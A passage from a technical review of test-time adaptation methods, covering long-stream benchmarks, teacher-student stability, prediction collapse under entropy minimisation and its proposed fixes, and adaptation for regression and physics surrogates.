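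4. After every 64 images, NOTE updates the stored statistics and takes one entropy step on γ and β, using the memory instead of the latest images.

If the first 500 images all show lorries, the memory holds 64 of them, and the m/n rule gives early and late lorries the same chance of being kept. Each new car then replaces a lorry until the memory holds equal numbers of both. The balancing relies on predicted classes, so it fails if the network classifies every car as a lorry.

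On CIFAR-10-C with images ordered by class, NOTE had an error of 21.1%, which was 15.1 points below LAME, the best earlier method. On shuffled images its error was 17.6%, against 17.8% for CoTTA. But Gong and colleagues built NOTE's new normalisation layer into the network during its original training, so these results do not apply directly to a downloaded model.

RoTTA (Yuan, Xie and Li, 2023) combines a class-balanced memory with CoTTA's slowly averaged teacher. According to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026), RoTTA updates the student on the memory at regular intervals and weights each image by how long it has been stored. It estimates the normalisation statistics with a running average, so a single batch containing only one class cannot change them much.

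Without such a memory, class order can reduce accuracy far more than the shift does. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024), in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, trained a network to recognise 62 kinds of land use on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 and tested it on images from 2013 to 2017. The frozen model was 68.9% accurate. On shuffled images, new statistics, Tent and CoTTA all did slightly worse, at 67.6% to 68.5%. When the images arrived ordered by class, all three fell to about 10%, even though Schirmer and colleagues had searched for each method's best settings. On the same ordered images, LAME, which changes only the outputs, reached 83.1%, and their method, STAD, reached 86.3% by tracking how the class vectors of the last layer drift over time. On shuffled images, STAD only matched the frozen model.

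### A stream of 7.5 million images

The 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C in a row make a stream of 750,000 images. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, suspected that this was too short to show whether a method stays stable. The corruptions also differ greatly in difficulty, so accuracy jumps at every change and hides slow trends. They built a new benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), as follows:

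1. Each image carries two corruptions. The severity of one falls in small steps while the severity of the other rises, as when fog turns to rain. Once the first has gone, a new one begins to replace the second.
2. To keep the difficulty constant, Press and colleagues measured the accuracy of a frozen ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every combination of corruptions and severities, 463 million corrupted images in all. They then chose sequences along which this accuracy stays close to 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard).
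3. Each step lasts for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, randomly cropped and flipped, and a run contains 7.5 million images. With three speeds and three orders of corruptions, each difficulty has nine runs.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent, averaged over the whole stream. ETA is EATA without its penalty.

| Method | ImageNet-C in a row | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
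| Frozen model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Robust pseudo-labels | 21.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On the shorter stream, CoTTA's accuracy was declining but still above the frozen model's at the end, and ETA's showed no sign of decline. On CCC, CoTTA fell below the frozen model at all three difficulties, and ETA ended near chance accuracy on Medium and Hard. Recomputing the statistics for each batch helped throughout, because it carries nothing from one batch to the next and so accumulates no errors.

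EATA was the only earlier weight-updating method that stayed more accurate than the frozen ResNet-50 on all of CCC. However, with a ViT-B/16 transformer, it beat the frozen model on the shorter stream (44.4% accuracy to 40.1%) but lost to it on CCC-Medium (38.5% to 42.0%). Raising the weight of the penalty made this worse.

### Why periodic resets work

RDumb uses the same loss as ETA and resets the weights to their source values every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. It uses no penalty, teacher or memory. On CCC-Medium, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 42.0% to 50.2%.

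Press and colleagues attribute the result to how quickly ETA learns. On the corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A reset therefore removes all accumulated errors and weakens predictions only briefly. A penalty that ties the weights to their source values restrains the model at every step, including the early ones when it needs to adapt. This is why ETA, which lacks this penalty, beat EATA by two points on the shorter stream, before its errors had built up.

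They chose RDumb's reset interval on the same tuning corruptions. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000, so the exact interval matters little once it is long enough. RDumb was also less sensitive than EATA to the entropy threshold E₀. At 0.7 times the maximum entropy, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance and RDumb's did not.

Resets do not always improve accuracy. On CCC-Hard, a Swin transformer was 9.3% accurate when frozen and 8.0% accurate with RDumb. Resetting to such an inaccurate model cannot help if the first updates afterward make it worse. A fixed schedule also resets models that are working well, and researchers have since looked for statistical signals that a reset is needed.

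### A teacher that never changes

In September 2026, Sójka and colleagues returned to the methods that use an averaged teacher, which many researchers believed to be stable. Their argument starts from the averaging formula. After n updates, the teacher's weights are:

θ_teacher = βⁿ θ₀ + (1 − β) Σᵢ βⁿ⁻ⁱ θᵢ

Here θ₀ are the source weights, θᵢ is the student after update i, and β is the decay that CoTTA calls α. A run of CCC with batches of 64 has about 117,000 updates. By the end, the first term is practically zero, so the teacher is effectively an average of past students, including whatever they learned from wrong pseudo-labels. A worse teacher gives worse pseudo-labels, which make the next student worse. Averaging slows this loop but doesn't stop it. The formula leaves out CoTTA's random restoration, but in the group's tests CoTTA still reached only 8.3% accuracy on CCC, compared with 16.8%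 for the frozen model.

Their remedy is to set β to 1, so that the teacher always keeps the source weights, and to use the student's predictions. The teacher's pseudo-labels are still often wrong, but they do not get worse over time. The student can outperform the teacher because the two receive different versions of each image, and the student must make its predictions or features agree across them.

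The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent. The consistency loss is from CoTTA, without its confidence-based averaging over altered copies or its weight restoration. The contrastive loss is from AdaContrast and is of the same kind as the one in TTT++.

| Training signal | Teacher | ImageNet-C once | ImageNet-C 20 times | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | none | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
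| None (new statistics) | none | 31.4 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| Consistency | averaged | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency | fixed | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive | averaged | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive | fixed | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

With an averaged teacher, both losses fail on the long streams. A fixed teacher prevents this, but with the consistency loss it does no better than just recomputing the statistics, which involves no learning. With the contrastive loss, it does about four to five points better than recomputing the statistics.

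A fixed teacher also limits how much the student can improve. CoTTA's full method reached 52.8% accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C stream, the best result of any method there, but only 35.4% with a fixed teacher. Sójka and colleagues suspect that CoTTA would eventually fail, however. With β raised to 0.9999, CoTTA beat the fixed teacher over 20 repetitions of a test sequence but had fallen below it by 100 repetitions.

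They object to RDumb because its accuracy drops sharply after each reset, whereas a reliable method should perform consistently, and because the best interval probably differs between streams. Their plot of accuracy over time does show the drops. But in their own comparison with batches of 64, RDumb averaged 53.3% accuracy over five long streams, two of them natural shifts in style, against 50.4% for AdaContrast with a fixed teacher, the best of the modified methods. With batches of 10, AdaContrast with a fixed teacher did better, at 48.8% against 46.2% for RDumb. An operator who needs steady accuracy might prefer the fixed teacher, but one who cares about the total number of errors has little reason to give up resets.

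### Settings chosen with labels

The comparisons above depend on settings such as the learning rate, and a user without labels cannot check which value is best. Boudiaf and colleagues had run into this problem when they moved Tent between scenarios, and Zhao and colleagues raised it again in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023). To measure the size of this problem on long streams, Sójka and colleagues tuned the learning rate in three ways and averaged accuracy over four datasets, on which the frozen model scored 41.4%.

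| Method | Default learning rate | Chosen with labels on ImageNet-C, reused elsewhere | Chosen with labels on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 51.2 | 40.0 | 59.5 |
| CoTTA, fixed teacher | 50.1 | 46.0 | 53.1 |
| RoTTA | 47.3 | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| RoTTA, fixed teacher | 52.3 | 52.4 | 52.5 |

CoTTA is 18 points better than the frozen model when tuned on labelled examples from every target dataset, but slightly worse than the frozen model when tuned on one dataset and used on the others. CoTTA with an averaged teacher is clearly better than with a fixed one only under the first kind of tuning.

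Tuning on a short stream can mislead in the same way. On the tuning corruptions, Press and colleagues found that EATA worked best with a penalty weight of 100, well below the published 2,000. The smaller weight raised accuracy on the 15 consecutive corruptions from 41.8% to 46.7%, level with RDumb, but lowered it on CCC-Hard from 8.7% to 3.8%. They reported EATA with the weight of 2,000, which favoured EATA on CCC. They also estimated each parameter's importance from the first 2,000 images of the stream, because EATA's official code used clean ImageNet images for this.

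Different settings probably also explain why the two groups' results for Tent conflict. Press and colleagues found that it stayed stable on CIFAR-10-C after 100 million images, while Sójka and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 20.1% after only 3 million, compared with 56.5% for the frozen model.

### Streams that do not wait

Standard tests pause the stream until the method has finished with each batch, so slow methods are not penalized. Sójka and colleagues timed methods on 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images using one graphics processor. The frozen model took 3.4 seconds, RoTTA 27.7, CoTTA 40.7 and MEMO 508.4. They ran CoTTA with one altered copy per uncertain image instead of 32. In their tests, using one copy changed accuracy little, except on CIFAR-10-C, where 32 copies did better.

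At these speeds, CoTTA handles about 246 images per second. On one pass through CIFAR-10-C, it was 82.2% accurate and a frozen copy of the network was 56.5% accurate. If a camera delivered 1,000 images per second and the frozen copy, running on a second processor, classified the images CoTTA could not reach, the combined accuracy would be about 0.246 × 82.2 + 0.754 × 56.5 ≈ 63%. Recomputing the normalisation statistics was 79.2% accurate on the same images, and it could keep up with the camera because it takes about as long as an ordinary prediction.

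## 2023 to 2026: Why entropy minimisation collapses onto a few classes

On long streams, Tent's accuracy can fall close to chance because the network ends up assigning nearly every image to the same class. Since 2023, several groups have tried to explain why this failure, called collapse, happens in some runs and not in others.

### A constant answer has the lowest possible entropy

If a network predicts "geyser" with complete certainty for every image, its predictions have zero entropy, the minimum of Tent's loss. On ImageNet, where the 1,000 classes are equally common, it would classify one image in a thousand correctly.

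The few parameters that Tent updates are enough to cause this collapse. In many transformers, the last normalisation layer feeds the classifier directly. Adding a vector b to that layer's shift β adds b · ωₖ to the score of class k for every image, where ωₖ is the class vector. If b points along the vector for "geyser", the geyser score rises whatever the image shows. Scaling up the scores can also lower entropy. For example, doubling scores of 2, 1 and 1 lowers it from 0.98 to 0.67 without changing the predicted class. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, observed both effects when they ran Tent on snowy images. The scores grew quickly and moved increasingly towards one dominant class.

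Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, give a bound on how far low entropy pushes the predictions together. Suppose every image in a batch gives its highest probability to the same class k, and let L be the batch's mean entropy. Then the average probability of class k satisfies:

p̄ₖ ≥ exp(−L)

The proof has two steps:

1. For a single image, pₖ is the largest probability, so −log pᵢ ≥ −log pₖ for every class i. Averaging with weights pᵢ gives H ≥ −log pₖ, which means pₖ ≥ exp(−H).
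2. Averaging over the batch gives p̄ₖ ≥ mean of exp(−H). Because the exponential function is convex, this mean is at least exp(−mean of H), which is exp(−L).

The class has at least 37% of the probability at L = 1, 61% at L = 0.5, and 90% at L = 0.1.

The bound holds whether or not the shared answer is correct. If every frame shows a lorry, a 90% share for "lorry" is what the operator wants. The bound also doesn't explain why a model would rank the same class first for images of different things. Kang and Guo attribute this to corruption, which pushes the image vectors of CLIP-like models closer together. On CIFAR-10 images, the average cosine between two image vectors rose from 0.79 on clean data to 0.92 under strong noise. They prove that the model ranks the same class first for all images if every image vector lies within a distance ε of one direction and one class leads all others along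 that direction by more than 2ε.

Real networks are far from meeting this condition. With an average cosine of 0.92, the image vectors lie about 0.29 from their common direction, so the leading class would need a lead of more than 0.57. In CLIP, the cosines for competing prompts usually differ by only a few hundredths. The theorem describes an extreme case that an actual network must reach gradually from a partial skew.

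### Three conditions that break Tent

In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended SAR, a method that several of them had published in 2023. They identified three conditions under which Tent fails: mixed shifts, very small batches, and an unbalanced class mix that changes over time. All three distort a batch's normalisation statistics, so the team compared networks with batch, group and layer normalisation.

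Tent's accuracy dropped sharply on batches of fewer than eight images when the model used batch normalisation, but in several tests it hardly depended on batch size when the model used group or layer normalisation. On shuffled images with strong noise, however, Tent improved a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation but made one with group normalisation worse than the frozen model. Tent did better on a vision transformer with layer normalisation, although a transformer differs from a ResNet in much more than its normalisation.

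The table shows accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. In the first column of results, the images arrive sorted by class.

| Network and method | Sorted by class | One image at a time | 15 corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, group normalisation, frozen | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Tent | 22.0 | 21.5 | 13.4 |
| SAR | 37.2 | 34.5 | 38.3 |
| SAR² | 51.7 | 53.8 | 43.3 |
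| Transformer, layer normalisation, frozen | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Tent | 47.3 | 47.7 | 16.5 |
| SAR | 58.0 | 56.3 | 57.1 |
| SAR² | 64.6 | 67.4 | 61.2 |

A frozen ResNet-50 with batch normalisation had 18.0% accuracy, which Tent reduced to 2.1% on sorted images and 0.1% on single images. Tent's averages with the other normalisation layers combine successes and near-total failures. On sorted images, it raised the group-normalised ResNet's accuracy from 28.4% to 49.4% on pixelated pictures but lowered it from 33.6% to 1.8% on foggy ones.

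### Filtering images and seeking flat minima

Niu and colleagues recorded the size of the gradient while Tent adapted the group-normalised ResNet to noisy images. At medium severity, the gradient stayed in a stable range. At the highest severity, it grew sharply as the predictions concentrated on one class, then fell almost to zero, as expected once every prediction is certain. They concluded that some images produce large, misleading gradients that cause the collapse.

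Limiting the gradients directly did not work well. With a tight limit, the network learned almost nothing, and with a looser one it still collapsed. The right limit also depends on the network and the data. SAR instead uses two indirect measures:

- It skips images whose entropy exceeds EATA's threshold, since large gradients are common among them.
- For the remaining images, it looks for parameters around which the entropy stays low in every direction, a flat minimum. A bad update from such a point does less damage.

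The second measure minimises the highest entropy found within a distance ρ of the current parameters θ. In practice, SAR computes the gradient g, moves uphill to θ + ρ g/‖g‖, computes the gradient again there, and uses this second gradient to update the original θ. With g = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.05, the uphill move is (0.03, 0.04).

As a last resort, SAR resets the parameters to their source values if a running average of the entropy becomes abnormally small. This happened only three times in all the experiments.

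Most of SAR's gain comes from the filter. Averaged over the three conditions, the transformer's accuracy was 37.2% with Tent, 52.9% with the filter, 55.8% with flat minima added and 57.1% with the reset as well. The filter also offsets most of the time added by SAR's extra gradient computation. In one test, only 12,710 of 50,000 images passed the filter, and SAR took 115 seconds, compared with 110 for Tent.

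SAR still fails on harder streams. When the ResNet went through all 15 corruptions without resets and the images were sorted by class, SAR reached 27.4% accuracy, below the frozen model's 30.6%. Its 2025 extension, SAR², reached 49.3%.

SAR² adds two penalties on the features that enter the last layer. One discourages correlations between feature dimensions. The other, which Niu and colleagues call inequity, starts from the average feature vector over all classes. That average should resemble no class in particular, so the classifier should be as uncertain as possible about it:

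I = log C − H(prediction for the average feature vector)

C is the number of classes. If the classifier confidently labels the average as "geyser", I is large. Because one batch rarely contains every class, SAR² stores a running average of the features for each predicted class and computes both penalties from these averages.

SHOT's diversity term has a similar purpose but acts on the predictions. With 64 images and 1,000 classes, an even average prediction would give each class a total probability of 0.064, while one confident image gives its class almost 1. The term therefore penalises confidence even when the answers are right. Added to Tent, it gave an average accuracy of 46.0% over the two networks, against 54.1% for the inequity penalty. The inequity penalty also kept confidence closer to accuracy. SAR² took 226 seconds in the same timing test, about twice as long as SAR.

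### Why accuracy first rises and then falls

If Tent works because confident predictions are usually right, removing the images that a network classifies correctly should remove most of the benefit. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Entropy Enigma*, using images with noise of medium severity. They removed the 45% of adaptation images that the network initially classified correctly and ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on held-out images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 with the full adaptation set. When they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses, accuracy still rose by 7.9 points.

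So entropy minimisation can help even if the top prediction is wrong for every image it learns from. Press and colleagues explain this by what happens to the features. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for up to 50,000 steps and measured two quantities on images from 16 classes:

- how tightly the features form clusters, using the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster;
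- how far the cluster centres are from the average features of clean images, after pairing each centre with a class.

The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. At first they stayed close to the features of clean images, and accuracy rose more where clustering improved more (correlation 0.70). Later they drifted away from those features, and accuracy fell more where the drift was larger (correlation −0.79). This fits a classifier whose last layer stays fixed, because tighter clusters then help only while they lie close to where the classes were when that layer was trained.

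Press and colleagues also used these changes to estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels. Their reasoning is that a network whose features are already well clustered will change few of its predictions during adaptation. Their method, weighted flips, works as follows:

1. Classify 1,000 images with the source model and rank the predictions by confidence.
2. Adapt with RDumb for 1,000 steps, just before its periodic reset.
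3. Classify the same images again and add up the confidence percentiles of those whose predicted class changed.
4. Convert the total x into an accuracy with 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66, a curve fitted to labelled data.

If 200 predictions change and their average percentile is 0.5, then x = 100 and the estimated accuracy is about 47%. Over 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 points on average, compared with 8.17 for the best previous method. But the previous method was more accurate on ImageNet-C, with an error of 2.23 points against 4.79. On ImageNet-A, the weighted flips estimate was off by 21.6 points. The curve needs labelled images from the source classes, though not from the target data.

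### A skew that exists before adaptation

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) argue that collapse originates before adaptation. The shift itself skews the predicted classes, which they call prediction bias, and entropy minimisation then amplifies the skew. They compared the predicted share of the most over-predicted class before and after Tent in four cases. Two use ImageNet-C. In the other two, a network trained on breast tissue images from one hospital had to find tumours in images from another.

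| Target data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Strong fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

The source model classified a quarter of the foggy images as geysers, probably because fog makes many pictures look like geysers. After adaptation with Tent, it classified nearly all of them that way. At hospital 4, where the initial predictions were mildly skewed, Tent reduced the skew.

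A simple case shows how the skew grows. Suppose a network separates normal tissue from tumours, and adaptation can change only b, a number added to every image's score for "normal". Seven images have a normal probability p of 0.8 and three have 0.2. The normal score minus the tumour score, z, is then +1.39 for the seven and −1.39 for the three. Each image changes b by η z p(1 − p), which is ±0.22 with a learning rate η of 1. The average change is (7 × 0.22 − 3 × 0.22) / 10 ≈ 0.09 towards "normal". The three tumour predictions move closer to the boundary, and once one of them crosses it, the next change towards "normal" is larger. With five images on each side, the changes cancel.

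Real networks have many adjustable parameters and can also separate the classes better, which may be why Tent helped at hospital 4. Nielen and colleagues attribute the failure at hospital 5 to partly merged clusters. More than half of the tumour images had moved to the normal side of the boundary, and Tent tightened the merged group instead of separating it.

An experiment by Niu and colleagues supports this account. Before starting Tent on strongly noisy images sorted by class, they took six steps to reduce the feature correlations and the inequity. Tent then reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 2.6% without this preparation. The experiment shows that the network's starting state can determine whether Tent collapses, but not that the skew alone was responsible, because the preparation changed two properties at once.

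The drift that Press and colleagues measured can occur in the same run as a strong initial skew. The skew explains an early collapse, and the drift explains why accuracy also falls after thousands of successful steps.

Nielen and colleagues dispute SAR's explanation. They measured the gradient that each image produced on the source model before adaptation, sorted the images by gradient size, and ran Tent separately on groups from different parts of the ranking. The results were nearly the same for every group, both in settings where Tent normally succeeds and in settings where it collapses. They conclude that the large gradients are an effect of collapse. This undermines the idea that a fixed set of high-gradient images causes the collapse, but because they measured gradients only at the start, gradients that grow later could still speed it up.

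They still expect SAR's entropy filter to work, but for a different reason. Uncertain images lie near the class boundary, and after a distribution shift, many of the images there have crossed over from another class and are misclassified. Skipping them stops the network from reinforcing those mistakes.

### Four fixes and what they assume

**Reweighting classes.** DSBR, a method from Nielen and colleagues, gives each predicted class the same total weight in the loss. It divides an image's entropy by K · P̂(ŷ), where K is the number of classes and P̂(ŷ) is a running estimate of how often the network predicts the image's class. In the example with ten images, the weights are 1/(2 × 0.7) = 0.71 for each of the seven and 1/(2 × 0.3) = 1.67 for each of the three, so the two groups' effects on b cancel and b doesn't change.

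Across pairs of hospitals, the ResNet's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, was 87.4% frozen, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with DSBR. Tent fell to about 50%, which is chance, on a substantial share of the pairs, but DSBR never did. DSBR's gain was so large because the frozen model mostly ranked the images correctly but set the threshold between the classes in the wrong place. The chance that a tumour image got a higher tumour score than a normal one was 97.0% with the frozen model and rose only to 98.8% with DSBR.

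DSBR assumes that frequent predictions are a sign of error. The hospital data suit this assumption because half of the images show tumours. DSBR's gains were smaller on three other medical collections with less balanced classes, and on brain scans the transformer did slightly worse with DSBR than when frozen (36.5% against 37.2%). The source models for the brain scans were also poor, so class imbalance is not the only possible explanation.

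**Aligning the average prediction.** Kang and Guo's method, CAMA, estimates the class mix π from the first batches and then minimises:

mean of H + λ · KL(p̄ ‖ π)

Here p̄ is the batch's average prediction, which the KL term keeps close to π. CAMA estimates π before any update, from how the network ranks the classes. Each image gives its first-ranked class a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, scaled to add up to one. With three classes, the first-ranked class gets 0.55 even if the network gave it a probability of 0.99, so overconfidence skews the estimate less.

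Kang and Guo prove that, with λ > 1, this loss rules out collapse in the worst case, when every image gets the same prediction p. The loss is then (1 − λ)H(p) − λ Σ pᵢ log πᵢ, and its only minimum is where p is proportional to π raised to the power λ/(λ − 1). For λ = 2 and π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the minimum is at about (0.66, 0.24, 0.11), so every class keeps some probability. With λ below 1, including plain entropy minimisation at λ = 0, the minimum puts all the probability on one class.

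CAMA sets λ so that the two terms have gradients of similar size, then weakens the alignment if the batch is small compared with the number of classes. With a batch of 64 images and 1,000 classes, the part of λ above 1 shrinks to 6% of its original value. The guarantee still holds, but the alignment only weakly counteracts collapse.

Frozen CLIP had an accuracy of 61.2% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 62.0% with Tent and 79.5% with CAMA. On ImageNet-C, the accuracies were 24.5%, 25.2% and 34.9%. Replacing the estimated π with the true class mix changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. But these benchmarks have equal or nearly equal class frequencies, so this result does not show that CAMA can estimate an uneven mix.

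**Asymmetric branches.** ZeroSiam, the method of Chen and colleagues, makes no estimate of the class mix. It computes each image's features once and classifies them twice:

1. The target branch applies the ordinary classifier and gives the user's prediction, pʳ.
2. The online branch first passes the features through a small linear layer, which starts as the identity, and then through the same classifier. This gives pᵒ.
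3. An update of the linear layer and the affine parameters lowers H(pᵒ) + D(pᵒ, pʳ), where D is the KL divergence taken in both directions. The update treats pʳ as a constant.

The idea is that a shortcut such as "always favour one class" is simple enough for the linear layer to learn quickly. The two branches then disagree, and D pulls the online branch back. Chen and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the network, that the entropy settles above zero. The loss is still zero if both branches give every image the same certain answer, so the protection against collapse has to come from the path that the updates take.

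**Aligning features with class vectors.** *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds on neural collapse, the pattern that NEO also uses. Despite its name, neural collapse is a property of well-trained networks, not a failure. Chen, Du and colleagues find that the features of each image line up with the vector of its class in the last layer. A shift breaks this alignment, and their method, NCTTA, restores it. Because the predicted class may be wrong, NCTTA aligns the features with a target that combines the network's confidence with how close the features are to each class vector. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 14.52% higher than Tent's. Both parts of the target come from the shifted network, so if fog has moved a picture's features close to the geyser vector, both could point to the wrong class.

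### When the true classes are unbalanced

A network may predict "lorry" for every image because the camera is facing a queue of lorries, or because the network is wrongly labelling everything a lorry. Any method that corrects a skew in the predictions has to distinguish these two cases.

DSBR can easily give too much weight to a misclassified image. If a batch contains 64 lorries and the network mistakes one for a car, that image gets 63 times the weight of each correctly classified one when the estimate comes from that batch alone. A running estimate with a longer memory includes more classes and reduces the problem. Nielen and colleagues tested memories of roughly 10 and 100 batches on ImageNet-C. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

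| Method | ResNet-50, shuffled | ResNet-50, sorted by class | Transformer, shuffled | Transformer, sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 31.4 | 31.4 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Tent | 32.2 | 30.3 | 51.9 | 53.0 |
| SAR | 36.7 | 37.8 | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| DSBR, short memory | 48.8 | 38.2 | 64.4 | 42.2 |
| DSBR, long memory | 49.7 | 46.8 | 64.9 | 56.2 |

(Niu and colleagues measured only 29.9% for their frozen transformer. Nielen and colleagues attribute their higher scores to a different installation of the software, so the numbers in the two tables are not directly comparable.)

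DSBR with a short memory lost 22 points on the transformer when the images arrived sorted by class, and scored well below Tent. With a long memory, it did no better than SAR on the sorted images. It did much better on streams that were unbalanced but not sorted, where its balanced accuracy on the transformer averaged 54.0%, 14.2 points above the frozen model.

CAMA faces the same difficulty because it assumes that each batch's average prediction represents the whole stream, whose class mix it estimates at the start and then keeps fixed. Kang and Guo acknowledge that it needs a memory buffer when neighbouring images tend to share a class. With a buffer, CAMA beat the other methods even when they had one too. But if the class mix changed permanently after the first batches, CAMA would keep aligning to an outdated estimate.

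ZeroSiam and SAR² do not require the classes in a batch to be equally common. As the streams became more unbalanced, ZeroSiam's linear layer moved further from the identity, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the layer absorbing stronger shortcuts. SAR² stores one average for each class however many images the class has, so a long run of lorry images does not dominate its penalties. On the images sorted by class, it had the highest average accuracy of the methods Niu and colleagues compared. SAR² still assigns images to classes by the network's own predictions, so it has no average with which to protect a class that the source model never predicts.

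## 2024 to 2026: Regression and physical simulation

A network that estimates a person's age from a photograph outputs one number, such as 43. It gives no class probabilities, so it has no prediction entropy to lower. Pseudo-labels fail as well. A classifier can turn a probability of 0.6 into a label of 1 and learn from the difference, but if the age network uses its own answer of 43 as the label, the error and the gradient are both zero. The conjugate loss that Goyal and colleagues derived for squared error, −½h², does have a gradient, but it falls without limit as the output h moves away from zero, so lowering it would only push the estimated age upwards.

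Regression is the prediction of quantities. Its largest outputs come from neural surrogates, which are networks trained to replace slow simulations. A numerical solver divides a metal part or a volume of fluid into thousands of cells and solves the physical equations over all of them. A surrogate learns from finished simulations and approximates the result in one pass. In *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a surrogate took 0.009 seconds to predict a fluid flow that took the solver 23.3 seconds to compute. AI weather models replace simulations of the atmosphere in much the same way.

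Surrogates become less accurate when a part has a new shape or a material has new properties. Such shifts are common because engineers use surrogates to explore new designs.

### Matching features in the directions that matter

Recomputing normalisation statistics on test data requires no class probabilities, but it is unreliable for regression. In *Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024) instead matched the features entering the last layer to statistics stored from the source data. Matching every feature channel sometimes made the loss diverge. In a ResNet trained to read house numbers as quantities, only 353 of the 2,048 channels varied on the source data, and the features occupied 14 dimensions.

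Their method, significant-subspace alignment (SSA), therefore matches only the directions that the source features use:

1. Before use, compute the mean and covariance of the source features. Keep the K directions vₖ with the largest variances λₖ (K = 100 by default).
2. For each target batch, subtract the source mean from the features and project them onto these directions. Compute the mean mₖ and variance sₖ² along each.
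3. Take a gradient step on the affine parameters γ and β to lower the loss

L = ½ Σₖ αₖ [(mₖ² + λₖ)/sₖ² + (mₖ² + sₖ²)/λₖ − 2]

The weight αₖ is 1 + |w · vₖ|, where w holds the weights of the last layer, so directions that affect the output count for more. Half of the expression in brackets is the sum of the KL divergences from source to target and from target to source, treating both as normal distributions. This sum is zero when mₖ = 0 and sₖ² = λₖ.

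Matching every channel fails because the loss divides by the variances. With αₖ = 1, a direction with variance 1 whose mean has moved by one standard deviation adds 1 to the loss. A nearly dead channel, with a source variance of 0.0001 and a target variance of 0.01, adds 49, although it may hardly affect the output.

The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average label, and negative for predictions worse than that. The digit network was trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits. The age network was tested on corrupted images of faces. The head-pose network was trained on one gender and tested on the other, and the house-price network was trained on inland areas of California and tested on coastal ones.

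| Method | Digits | Age | Head pose | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.406 | −0.678 | 0.706 | 0.605 |
| New normalisation statistics | 0.396 | 0.654 | 0.746 | 0.318 |
| Matching all channels | diverged | 0.705 | 0.753 | diverged |
| SSA | 0.511 | 0.731 | 0.778 | 0.639 |

Elsewhere in the paper, the frozen model's average on the faces is 0.020. Another baseline, variance minimisation, had an R² of −685 on the digits, with a typical error of about 76 on labels from 0 to 9. Most of SSA's benefit comes from choosing the directions, since the weights αₖ raised R² on the digits only from 0.508 to 0.511.

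SSA does not control features outside its K directions. *Predictive Spectral Calibration for Source-Free Test-Time Regression* (Nguyen, Huynh and Pham, 2026) matches features more closely inside the subspace those directions span and adds a penalty for drift outside it. In its experiments, average R² on corrupted faces was 0.583 with SSA, 0.604 with the closer matching, and 0.619 with both the closer matching and the penalty. On the digits, the penalty reduced R² from 0.473 to 0.457. The best setting therefore depends on the shift, and a user has no labels to choose it with.

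They also prove a bound on how far the average prediction can move from its source value, and present it as a guarantee of reliability. Because the last layer is linear, the average prediction stays the same if the target features have the same mean as the source features. This is correct for corrupted copies of the same faces, whose ages haven't changed. But if the age network moves from a university to a retirement home, it biases predictions towards the younger source average. A diversity term causes a similar bias when all the images show lorries.

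### D-optimal statistics for simulations

The same concern applies to surrogates, because a new physical parameter usually changes the correct output. Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *SIMSHIFT* to measure how surrogates cope. It has four industrial tasks:

- hot rolling, which presses a metal slab into a sheet;
- sheet metal forming, which bends a sheet with a punch;
- the rotor of an electric motor at the speed where it would burst;
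- a heat sink that cools electronics, simulated in 3D with about 4.4 million points per case.

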